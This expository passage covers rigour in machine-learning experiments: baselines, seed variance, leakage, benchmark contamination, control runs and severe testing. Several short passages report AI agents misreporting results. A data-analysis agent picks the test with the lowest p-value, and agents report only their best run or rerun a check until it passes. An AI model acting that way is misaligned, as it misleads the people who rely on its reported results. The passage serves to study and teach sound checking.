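The review compared newly tuned simple baselines with neural methods run at their published settings. The original researchers had reported those settings as best on the same data, so the comparison seems reasonably fair, though a new search might have helped some of the neural methods. A larger follow-up by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

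The second field uses neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow. Standard solvers divide space into a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate answer. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two rules for comparing the speed of a neural solver with that of a standard one. The two solvers must have either equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard solver must be an efficient one for the equation. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule.

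McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver did better in seven. The most-cited article in their review had reported a neural solver up to 1,000 times faster than a standard one on a 64-by-64 grid. Against a better standard solver on a 7-by-7 grid, it was only seven times faster. The second most-cited article had reported a neural method 24 times faster than its baseline, but against a stronger baseline the method was ten times slower. The ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited articles on simpler problems, so that proportion may not hold for the whole field. But articles with fair baselines also tended to report smaller gains, as one would expect if weak baselines were producing many of the large ones.

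Selective reporting makes published results look even better. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 articles with 60 others that used a type of neural solver known to be slower than standard solvers. In the first group, 80% of abstracts mentioned speed or compute use relative to standard solvers, compared with 8% in the second. A researcher who looks for a baseline by reading abstracts will therefore mostly see neural networks beating standard solvers.

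Neither review estimates how common weak baselines are in machine learning as a whole, because both teams studied fields where they already had reason to suspect a problem. But the reviews show that many papers with weak baselines passed peer review at leading conferences and journals.

### Baselines in language-model reasoning

Similar problems appeared in 2025 in research on training language models to reason. In a typical paper, researchers train a model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning and compare it with the same model before training. This baseline is easy to choose but harder to evaluate properly, because its score depends on the prompt, the parser that extracts its answers, the length limit and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word.

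Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers of this kind. In most of them, the untrained model's reported score was far below its score in the official release or in standardised evaluations. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the properly evaluated untrained model. Reinforcement learning may have mainly taught these models to write answers in the format the parser required, and a better prompt could have done that without training.

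*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, reported that even random rewards raised a model's score on 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 points. It reported a score of 49% for the untrained model, but the standardised figure is 64.3%. If the trained model's score of about 70% is right, the gain over a properly evaluated baseline was about 6 points.

A reader commenting on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a cross-post of the analysis, rightly objected that this calculation mixes scores from two different evaluations. A better evaluation might raise the trained model's score by 15 points too, leaving the gain unchanged. The researchers agreed that both models should ideally be evaluated in the same way, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The analysis shows that these papers provide too little evidence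 for their claims, but not that the claims are false. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, later linked the conflicting results in this area to how well a model already suits the task. *Spurious Rewards* itself had reported that its effect often failed to appear in other model families.

Testing trained and untrained models side by side gives much stronger evidence. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, did this for many publicly released models and is the source of the standardised figure of 64.3%. To interpret its results, we first need to know how much scores vary by chance.

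### Where seed variance comes from

Training the same model twice with different seeds usually gives different scores. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the training data and which units dropout switches off. The split between training and test sets is often random too. Language models add randomness at test time, because they may answer the same question differently each time.

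Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured many of these sources separately on five tasks involving images, text and proteins. They trained each model 200 times, changing one source of randomness and keeping the others fixed. Resampling the data had the largest effect. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and changing the order of the data or repeating the hyperparameter search each had about the same effect as changing the starting weights. Papers that report several seeds often change only the starting weights, which leaves out most of the uncertainty.

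Much of the variation from resampling comes from the limited size of the test set. If a model answers each of n test examples correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 90%, that is about 0.95 points with 1,000 examples and 0.3 points with 10,000. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula matched their measurements fairly well.

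Tests of reasoning are often much smaller. AIME'24, which many papers use, has 30 questions from a school mathematics competition, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each without retraining them, and scores on AIME'24 varied by up to 15 points between seeds. Running the same model on a different computing cluster changed its average score by up to 8 points. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, but each figure is an average over only three seeds, so the difference could be due to chance.

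Henderson and colleagues showed that this variation can look like progress. They ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups as if they were different methods. The average learning curves looked clearly different, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016. The experiment works as a negative control, since there was no real difference to find. We can't tell from one split how often this happens, but it shows that five runs per method can produce a convincing false result.

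### The standard error of a difference

A researcher can estimate how much of a gain chance could explain. Let s_A and s_B be the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across seeds, and n_A and n_B the numbers of runs. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

SE = √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B).

It measures how much the difference would typically vary if someone repeated the whole experiment with new seeds.

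Suppose a new method beats the baseline by 0.5 points, with three seeds per method and a standard deviation across seeds of 0.4 points for both. The standard error of the difference is √(0.16/3 + 0.16/3) ≈ 0.33. Dividing the gain by the standard error gives t ≈ 1.5. With so few runs, this corresponds to p ≈ 0.2, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would appear about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to +1.4 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a small loss to a large gain.

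The new method may still be better, because an experiment with three seeds would usually fail to detect a true gain of 0.5 points. Only about one such experiment in five would reach the conventional threshold of p < 0.05. Statisticians call this probability the power of a test, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. Raising the power to 80% in this example would take about 11 seeds per method.

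The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but runs that share one data split and one hyperparameter search tend to be high or low together. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of the average of k such runs as

Var = σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) ρσ²,

where σ² is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs. If ρ is 0.5, the variance never falls below σ²/2, so even a hundred runs are no better than two independent ones. This is close to what they found when they changed only the starting weights. In the most favourable task, adding more runs never did better than two fully independent runs, each with its own hyperparameter search. Changing every source except the hyperparameter search did much better at the same cost. For 100 runs it took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for repeating the search each time.

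The same calculation applies to reasoning models. Using ten seeds per model on AIME'24, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and nine models that others had trained from it with reinforcement learning. The original model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8. The best of the three Open-RS models averaged 31.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.7, so it gained 2.6 points with a standard error of 2.9. The original Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10–15 points on several benchmarks. DeepScaleR averaged 37.0%, a gain of 8.3 points (t ≈ 3.2), and gained about as much on the following year's competition. The researchers concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly across benchmarks.

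Some of the other models are harder to judge. STILL-3 gained 6 points on AIME'24, which gives t ≈ 2.6 and would pass the usual threshold if it were the only comparison. But nine models on six benchmarks make 54 comparisons, and two or three would pass by chance even if no model had improved. STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points on the newer competition, which chance could easily explain, so it seems right to be suspicious of its AIME'24 result.

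Larger gains were easy to confirm. OpenThinker, a model trained on worked solutions, scored 30.5% on AIME'24, compared with 12.3% for the model it started from. The choice of baseline still mattered. Reinforcement learning raised one model's score from 64.3% to 79.4% on the set of 500 problems, but the developer's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 82.9%. On AIME'24, the reinforcement-learning version scored higher, with 28.0% compared with 15.7% for the instruction-tuned version.

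The ten seeds in this study cover only randomness at test time, since each method had one trained model. They can show that a particular model is better, but not that training another one the same way would give the same gain. They also don't remove the uncertainty from having only 30 questions.

### Reporting the best of several runs

Choosing which run to report can produce an apparent gain even when two methods are identical. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.4 points, reporting the best of five seeds adds about 0.47 points, almost the entire gain in the example above. The table shows the effect for other numbers of runs, and the chance that the best run beats a single run of an identical method.

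| Runs to choose from | Average points added | Chance of beating one run of an identical method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.47 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 91% |
| 20 | 0.75 | 95% |

Reporting the best run for both methods raises their scores equally only if the scores vary equally between runs. If the new method has a standard deviation of 0.6 points and the baseline 0.2, taking the best of five runs adds 0.70 points to the new method and 0.23 to the baseline on average, so the new method gains 0.47 points on the baseline only because its scores vary more.

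Selecting the best seeds or runs has a long history in reinforcement learning. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) noted that several well-known codebases included code to search for the best random seed. Henderson and colleagues found published papers that averaged only the best few of their runs. Research agents that report only their best run inflate their results in the same way.

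A less obvious version is to report the highest score a model reached at any point in training. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that the published score for a method called CURL was of this type, while the lower published score for DER, an older method, came from the end of training. When they evaluated DER the same way as CURL, it scored far above CURL's published result, and their own runs strongly suggested that DER was the better method.

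Picking the best of five models is sensible for someone who wants to use one of them. The researcher can choose it on validation data, report its score on test data not used in the choice, and give the baseline five attempts too. The result then describes the procedure of training five models and keeping one, which takes five times as much compute as training one.

### When repeated runs cost too much

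The usual objection to these checks is that they take too much compute. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time. On a smaller benchmark of 26 games, they ran five algorithms 100 times each and found that the usual summary, the median score across games, needed about 50 to 100 runs to be reliable, while most papers had used three or five runs. For the largest language models, even a second training run may not be feasible.

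Comparing single runs saves compute but is unreliable. In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, it missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and found a false improvement in about 10% of cases where the methods were equally good. Even if the gain of 0.5 points in the example above were real, the baseline would still win about 19% of single-run comparisons.

Asking a finished model the same questions ten times requires no extra training, so the objection that repeated runs take too much compute hardly applies to test-time randomness. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks such as AIME'24.

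Researchers can train smaller models as proxies and run many seeds on them to estimate seed variance, which can expose a gain that was only luck. But a gain on a small model may not hold at full size. For example, the advantage of new optimisers over AdamW shrinks as models grow. Testing several sizes shows whether a gain is growing or shrinking, but researchers still have to assume that the trend continues.

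Pairing makes each run more informative. The researcher gives both methods the same data split and data order in each pair of runs, then looks at the difference within each pair, so that a hard split lowers both scores and mostly cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between paired scores, the standard deviation of the differences is

s_d = √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B).

In the example, a correlation of 0.75 between paired scores would reduce the standard deviation of their differences from 0.57 to 0.28 and halve the standard error to 0.16. With three pairs, p would still be about 0.09, because three differences are too few to estimate their spread well. With five pairs and the same average gain, p would be about 0.02. Using the same seed number does not guarantee any correlation, especially if the two networks have different shapes and so can't share starting weights. The researcher has to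 check that the paired scores rise and fall together.

When more runs are impossible, researchers can still report how uncertain their results are. Agarwal and colleagues recommend confidence intervals instead of a verdict of significant or not significant, partly because readers often mistake a non-significant result for proof of no effect. They also recommend averaging the middle half of all scores, which ignores extreme results and needs fewer runs than the median. With only three runs, their method of computing confidence intervals produces intervals that are too narrow.

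A team that can do only one large run per method can estimate the seed variance from smaller models. If the smaller models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points across seeds, single runs of two equally good methods would typically differ by about 0.57 points (0.4 × √2) by chance. The team can report that figure beside its gain of 0.5 points and state the assumption that large models vary about as much as small ones.

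## Checks for leakage, and control runs

Leakage occurs when a model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use, which makes its score too high. A new method whose model had access to the answers can beat a well-tuned baseline with every seed and still be no better.

### The main forms of leakage

Some leaks happen because the researcher prepares all the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Suppose a researcher has data on 100 patients, half of them ill, with 10,000 gene measurements per patient that are pure noise. The researcher picks the 20 measurements that best separate the ill patients from the healthy ones, then trains on half of the patients and tests on the other half. These measurements also separate the two groups in the test set, because the researcher used the test patients' data to choose them. A simple classifier that adds them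 up would get more than 90% of the test patients right, but would do no better than chance on new patients.

Duplicates are another common cause. If the same photograph is in both the training and test sets, the model can memorize its label. Suppose a classifier gets 70% of new photographs right and 100% of those it was trained on. If 10% of the test photographs are also in the training set, it scores 73%. Researchers sometimes create duplicates themselves when they repeat examples of a rare category to balance the data before splitting it. Tissue images from one patient cause a similar problem if they are split between the two sets, because the model can learn features peculiar to that patient.

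A feature (one column of the input data) can also stand in for the label. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, mention a study that tried to predict high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for it. A doctor making a first diagnosis wouldn't have that information.

In forecasting, leakage can happen when a model trains on data from after the date it predicts. For example, a model that predicts electricity demand on 14 May shouldn't train on data from 15 May. A random split puts neighbouring days in both the training and test sets, so the model only has to fill in gaps, which is much easier than forecasting.

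With language models, there is also a risk that the test questions were in the pretraining data, the large collection of text the models first learn from. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 40% of a mathematics problem, ending at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, generated a different question.

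Kapoor and Narayanan also count it as leakage when a test set doesn't represent the cases a claim is about. Their example is a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest. This definition is broader than usual, since the model doesn't receive any information it shouldn't have, but an unrepresentative test set like this one also inflates scores.

### Leakage in published science

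Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields. Every review had found leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. By May 2024, the list on their project's web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Princeton University), had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

We can't infer from these totals how common leakage is overall. One review on the list found problems in 156 of 171 law papers, while a medical one found them in 3 of 15, and reviewers may be more likely to examine fields where they suspect errors. But most reviews checked only the papers, not the code, so they probably missed some cases. Leakage also gets into leading journals. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a cancer study published in *Nature* in 2020 had over 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

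Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars. They found 12 papers that tested their predictions on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four had leaks, the same four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. One had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. If a program estimates missing values from all the other columns, including the outcome, the estimates can reveal whether a war broke out. Two more reused the resulting dataset incorrectly, and the fourth used features that stood in for the outcome.

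After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the probability that a model rates a random case of war as riskier than a random case of peace. They say that nobody could have found any of these errors by reading the papers alone.

### Contaminated benchmarks

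Benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions in training, became a prominent problem in 2025 and 2026. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs from public software projects, and most leading developers reported scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended switching to another benchmark. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks.

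This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, which lowers scores. With errors in both directions, a score of 80% on this benchmark is hard to interpret.

Wu and colleagues measured contamination more directly, using MATH-500, the 500 mathematics problems from the previous section. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. The researchers repeated the test on a benchmark released in May 2025, after the Qwen models. Neither model completed any of those problems word for word, and Qwen answered only 2% correctly. This makes it unlikely that Qwen was simply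 good at guessing how mathematics problems end.

### Five tests for leakage

No single test finds every form of leakage. The table shows which forms each test can find.

| Test | Preparing data before the split | Duplicates | Stand-in feature | Training on the future | Seen in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | Yes, if that step uses the labels | Only copies that the code makes after shuffling | No | No | No |
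| Search for near-duplicates | No | Yes | No | No | Only if the training data are public |
| Train on one feature | No | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Split by time or group | No | Only if copies fall in the same group | No | Yes | No |
| Collect fresh test data | Yes | Yes | Only if collected before the outcome is known | Yes | Yes |

In a label-shuffling check, the researcher reassigns the labels at random among the examples and reruns everything from the raw data to the final score, which should be no better than chance. In the gene example, choosing the 20 best measurements for the shuffled labels would still give a score above 90%, which would reveal the leak. But if the researcher chooses the measurements before shuffling, the score falls to about 50% and the check passes despite the leak. Shuffling would also fail to reveal a leak introduced when someone else filled gaps in the dataset,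 unless the researcher could repeat that step.

Chance performance depends on how common each label is. If 90% of patients are healthy, a model that calls everyone healthy scores 90%. Scores also vary between shuffles. With 200 test examples and two equally common labels, the standard deviation is about 3.5 points, so a single score of 55% isn't worrying. Averaging the scores from several shuffles gives a clearer answer.

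Label shuffling cannot reveal a feature that encodes the true label. For example, the drugs a patient takes can give away the diagnosis. After shuffling, they no longer match the patient's label, so the model scores at chance and the check passes, even though the real experiment still has the leak. Shuffling also misses photographs that appear in both the training and test sets, because the two copies will often get different labels and memorising the first doesn't help with the second. It misses test answers that a language model has memorised, because those no longer match the labels either.

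A near-duplicate search starts with exact copies, which a program can find after removing differences in spacing and capital letters. It then finds the most similar training example for each test example, using shared word sequences for text or numerical summaries for images. The researcher sorts the pairs by similarity, looks at the top 50 or so, removes the real copies and scores the model again. The search misses reworded or translated questions, and different images of the same patient. If a developer keeps the training data secret, outsiders can instead give the model the first part of a test question and check whether it recites the rest, as Wu and colleagues did. This test can miss leakage too, because a model may benefit from having seen a question that it can't recite.

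To test a suspicious feature, the researcher trains a small model on it alone. If that model does almost as well as the full one, the researcher should find out when and how the feature was recorded. The test can also catch a column filled in after the event, such as the date a patient left hospital. It misses leaks that need two features together. For example, admission and discharge dates may each reveal little about how ill a patient was, but the difference between them gives the length of stay. A single strong feature may also be legitimate, and it takes knowledge of the subject to tell.

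Splitting by time means training on everything before a certain date and testing on everything after it. Splitting by group keeps related examples together, so all images from one patient go in either the training set or the test set. If the score is much lower than with a random split, the random split was probably leaking. The split should match the claim, so a model meant for new hospitals should be tested on hospitals it hasn't seen. Neither kind of split reveals a feature that stands in for the label, such as the use of blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure, because patients in the test set take those drugs too.

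The most general test for leakage is to score the model on fresh data, collected after the researcher has frozen the model and all the data preparation. This test can still miss a stand-in feature if the new patients already have a diagnosis and a prescription. A lower score on fresh data might indicate leakage, but it might also mean that the new questions are harder. Scoring a second model that is unlikely to have seen the old questions helps separate these explanations, because harder questions should lower both models' scores.

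### Positive and negative controls

Label shuffling is a control run, an experiment whose correct result is known in advance. A negative control should show no effect, while a positive control should show an effect that the researcher has deliberately introduced.

For a positive control, a researcher could add a column that copies the label but is wrong 10% of the time. A working classifier should score about 90% or better. If it scores 60%, the code is losing information, and an earlier finding of "no effect" from the same code is weak evidence. Leakage tests need positive controls too. If a researcher slightly alters 20 training examples, puts them in the test set and finds that the near-duplicate search catches only 12, the search will probably miss many real duplicates as well.

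A well-known negative control comes from research on explaining image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, and people often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. The random network had learned nothing, so its maps should have looked very different. With some methods, such as guided backpropagation, the maps barely changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained network.

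Other methods, such as Grad-CAM, produced different maps and passed. Passing shows that a map depends on what the network has learned, but the map may still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Random rewards as a negative control

A negative control also changed how researchers interpreted results on training language models to reason. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced this reward with others that contained less information or none. One gave each response a reward of 1 with a probability of 50%, regardless of content. Another rewarded only responses that matched a particular wrong answer.

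The 21.4-point gain from random rewards, mentioned in the previous section, was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Correct rewards raised the same model's score by 29.1 points, and rewards for wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, mostly stayed flat or got worse with random or wrong rewards.

Chandak and colleagues argued that the untrained model's reported score was too low. If so, all of these gains are too large, but the 7.7-point gap between correct and random rewards doesn't depend on that score. This gap is the best estimate of how much the information in the reward added to the trained model's score. A paper that reports a 20-point gain for a new kind of reward on this model therefore needs a comparison with random rewards.

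Shao and colleagues also tested two published training methods that use little or no labelled data. Both worked well on Qwen models but often produced no gain on other models. The researchers recommended testing new rewards on several model families.

It is still unclear why random rewards help. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues point to a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. They show that this limit can make the model's common behaviours even more common, even when the rewards contain no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves problems by writing code that it can't run, and the share of such responses rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%.

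These figures suggest that the change in style explains only part of the gain. If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, raising the share of responses using code from 65% to 90% would have raised the score by about 8 points, and using code every time by about 11.5. The remaining 10 or more points must have come from better answers within each style. The change in style also doesn't easily explain a result in *Mirage or Method?*, where Wu and colleagues found two tasks on which such rewards helped a Llama model that almost never writes code.

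*Reasoning or Memorization?* instead blames contamination, concluding that random rewards helped Qwen recall memorised answers on MATH-500. Its researchers generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen on them. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable. But long arithmetic expressions are quite different from competition problems, so random rewards might have failed on them for another reason. Shao and colleagues' own results also partly support the contamination explanation. On the 2025 AIME competition, written after the models' training data ended, all the rewards other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

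*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against contamination because none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But Qwen2.5-Math could still have been trained on the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate and considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and settings.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) rules out the simple explanation that some models happened to receive more rewards for good answers. It trained two versions of the same OLMo model, saved shortly before and after a change in its training data, on identical responses with identical random rewards. Over 16 pairs of runs, the two versions still had different outcomes, so the difference must come from what each had already learned.

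### Testing whether an agent can tell signal from noise

Controls can also test an AI agent that analyses data. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested the agent GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets from the BLADE benchmark, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. The agent analysed the data and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes").

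For the negative control, the researchers shuffled every column of a dataset independently, which removes any relationship between the columns. They also made five smaller changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with labels such as "feature1", swapped the names around while leaving the written descriptions intact, or began the question with a strong opinion that the answer was "yes" or "no". They ran each of the five versions 20 times on the real data and 20 times on the shuffled data, so each dataset had 100 answers from real data and 100 from shuffled data.

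Two checks then compare the answers. The Yes check asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. It draws 10,000 random samples from the 100 answers, with repetition allowed, and passes if fewer than 5% of the sample averages are 50 or lower. The Overlap check measures how similar the answers on real and shuffled data are:

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx,

where each f is a smooth curve showing how often the agent gave each answer x from 0 to 100. An OVL of 0 means that the two sets of answers don't overlap at all, and 1 means that they are identical. The researchers required a value below 0.2.

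They first tried the checks on artificial data with a known amount of signal, as a positive control. The other columns could explain 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation in the outcome. As the signal grew, the agent's answers generally moved towards "yes" and overlapped less with its answers on shuffled data. The two exceptions were datasets where the question was about an effect in the opposite direction.

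| Yes check | Overlap check | Meaning | Real datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | A stable "yes" that depends on the data | 5 |
| Pass | Fail | A "yes" that may not come from the data | 1 |
| Fail | Pass | Some signal, but too little for a "yes" | 0 |
| Fail | Fail | No evidence for a "yes" | 5 |

The dataset that passed only the Yes check was about class sizes in Californian schools. The agent's average answer was 55.8, but the OVL was 0.28. A mortgage dataset had a slightly lower average, 53.5, and passed both checks with an OVL of 0.10. Someone who looked only at the averages would have trusted the schools result at least as much as the mortgage result.

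According to the paper, a "yes" is not well supported in six of the 11 datasets. In five of those six, the agent's average answer was "no", which may well be correct. One of these datasets comes from a disputed claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people. Relying on a single run is risky, because the agent answered "yes" at least once on each of the 11 datasets. Five runs were enough to classify most datasets reliably, but the schools, mortgage and football datasets needed many more.

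The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship even in shuffled data. When Rewolinski and colleagues read these analyses, they found that the agent had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value.

Asking an agent to judge an analysis's reliability did not replace the checks. A second agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repetitions would give a more positive answer. These estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual results on real data, but only 0.18 on shuffled data, where there was no real effect to find.

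The results also depend on what counts as noise. In a stricter version, where the comparison data contained a weak signal that explained 1% of the variation, the football and mortgage datasets no longer passed because the agent tended to answer "yes" even to the weak signal. A tiny effect can be statistically significant in a large dataset, so the agent may be right that an effect exists even if the effect is too small to justify spending money on smaller classes.

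Both checks would miss an analysis that is consistently wrong about a real pattern. If richer schools have both smaller classes and better results, an agent might wrongly conclude every time that small classes cause the better results. Shuffling the columns removes that pattern, so the agent would answer "no" on the shuffled data and pass both checks. Shuffling every column separately can also produce impossible combinations of values, and an agent might notice that something is wrong. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest trying controls that keep the data more realistic. They tested mainly one agent, on public datasets it may have seen in training.

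Human analysts also disagree on such questions. The researchers had three data scientists score 29 earlier human reports on the football question on the same scale, and 76% of the reports came out as "yes", compared with 86% of the agent's analyses. The human answers were spread more evenly, while the agent's clustered around 40 and 70. Some of the agent's instability therefore probably comes from the question itself, which competent people can analyse in different ways.

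## What separates careful checking from box-ticking

Researchers can run any of the checks described so far and learn nothing from them. For instance, a researcher who shuffles the labels too late to reveal the leak in the gene example can still truthfully report that the label-shuffling check passed.

In careful checking, the researcher chooses a check because a particular fault is plausible in the experiment, the check would probably fail if that fault were present, and the result can change the work or the claim. Box-ticking means running or reporting checks in a way that could not change the work or the claim. Both definitions describe behaviour, so a supervisor can apply them without knowing what the researcher was thinking.

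### Severe tests

A good check would probably fail if something were wrong, which is close to what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severity. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data are no evidence for a claim if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement and had little ability to find flaws. She calls this "bad evidence, no test".

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and the hypothesis must be very unlikely to have passed so well if it were false. A sanity check tests the hypothesis that a certain fault is absent. Mayo (2004), in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, similarly says that a test gives good evidence that an error is absent if it did not detect the error but very probably would have if the error were present.

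One of her examples is a cancer study at Duke University, where over 100 patients signed up for treatment chosen by a prediction model. The model's developers had run a standard check called cross-validation, which tests a model on data held out from training. But according to a student who raised the alarm, they kept only the samples that fitted the model best and removed more than half of the original ones, so the model was almost certain to pass. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the training and test data properly separate, the predictions were no better than chance.

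Severity depends on the fault as well as the check. Passing the lenient single-batch test is good evidence against NaN gradients but no evidence against an unused layer. Mayo warns about a similar mistake in statistics. Seeing one white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it is very little evidence that 90% of swans are white.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 20 out of every 100 experiments have a bug. A useful check catches 70% of the bugs and raises a false alarm in 5% of the experiments without one. It fails 14 of the 20 experiments with a bug and 4 of the 80 without. Of the 82 that pass, 6 have a bug, so

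P(bug | pass) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 7%.

After a failure, the chance of a bug is 14/18, or about 78%.

Now suppose a ritual check fails 5% of experiments whether or not they have a bug. It fails 1 of the 20 with a bug and 4 of the 80 without one. Of the 95 that pass, 19 have a bug, so the chance of a bug is still 20%.

*The Certainty Bound* (2026) measures this difference by leverage, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. A failed check multiplies the odds of a bug by this factor, which is 0.70/0.05 = 14 for the useful check and 1 for the ritual one. The paper calls leverage only "severity-like" because a single number doesn't show which error the check can detect.

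Repeating a check until it passes makes it less severe. Suppose an agent runs the useful check up to three times with different seeds, stops at the first pass, and reports only that pass. If the attempts are independent, all three will fail in 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the experiments with a bug, so the detection rate falls from 70% to 34%. A reported pass then leaves a 14% chance of a bug instead of 7%. If the agent reported every attempt, and the record showed two failures followed by a pass, the chance of a bug would be about 94%.

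Statisticians disagree about whether the agent's rule for stopping matters once they have the full record, but neither side's view justifies leaving out failed attempts. Mayo thinks the rule matters because it affects how often the method leads to a wrong conclusion. Many Bayesians think that only the probability of the observed results under each hypothesis matters, so two failures and a pass mean the same whether or not the agent had planned three attempts.

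### When a check is worth running

Checks also cost time, and some are not worth it. The expected value of a check is

V = p·d·L − c − (1 − p)·f·a,

where p is the chance of a bug, d is the share of bugs the check catches, L is the loss avoided by catching one, c is the cost of running the check, f is the false-alarm rate and a is the cost of investigating a false alarm.

Suppose the check takes an hour, a false alarm takes five hours to investigate, and a bug in a published result wastes 100 hours. The false-alarm rate is 5% throughout the table.

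| Situation | p | d | L (hours) | Value (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful check before publishing | 20% | 70% | 100 | +12.8 |
| Ritual check before publishing | 20% | 5% | 100 | −0.2 |
| Useful check, but nobody acts on a failure | 20% | 70% | 0 | −1.0 |
| Useful check on a quick trial run | 20% | 70% | 5 | −0.5 |
| Useful check on code that has barely changed since it last passed | 1% | 70% | 100 | −0.5 |

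In the third row, nobody investigates false alarms either, so the only cost is the hour spent on the check.

The formula shows why careful checking needs all three conditions. A check that would probably fail has a high d, a plausible fault has a high p, and L is above zero only if someone acts on the result. If d, p or L is close to zero, the check wastes time, so skipping it can be the careful choice, as in the last two rows.

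After one pass, a second check that is equally good and catches bugs independently is worth 3.9 hours. A third is worth 0.5 hours and a fourth loses 0.7, so under these assumptions further checks stop being worthwhile after the third. Real checks often miss the same bugs, which makes the later ones worth even less.

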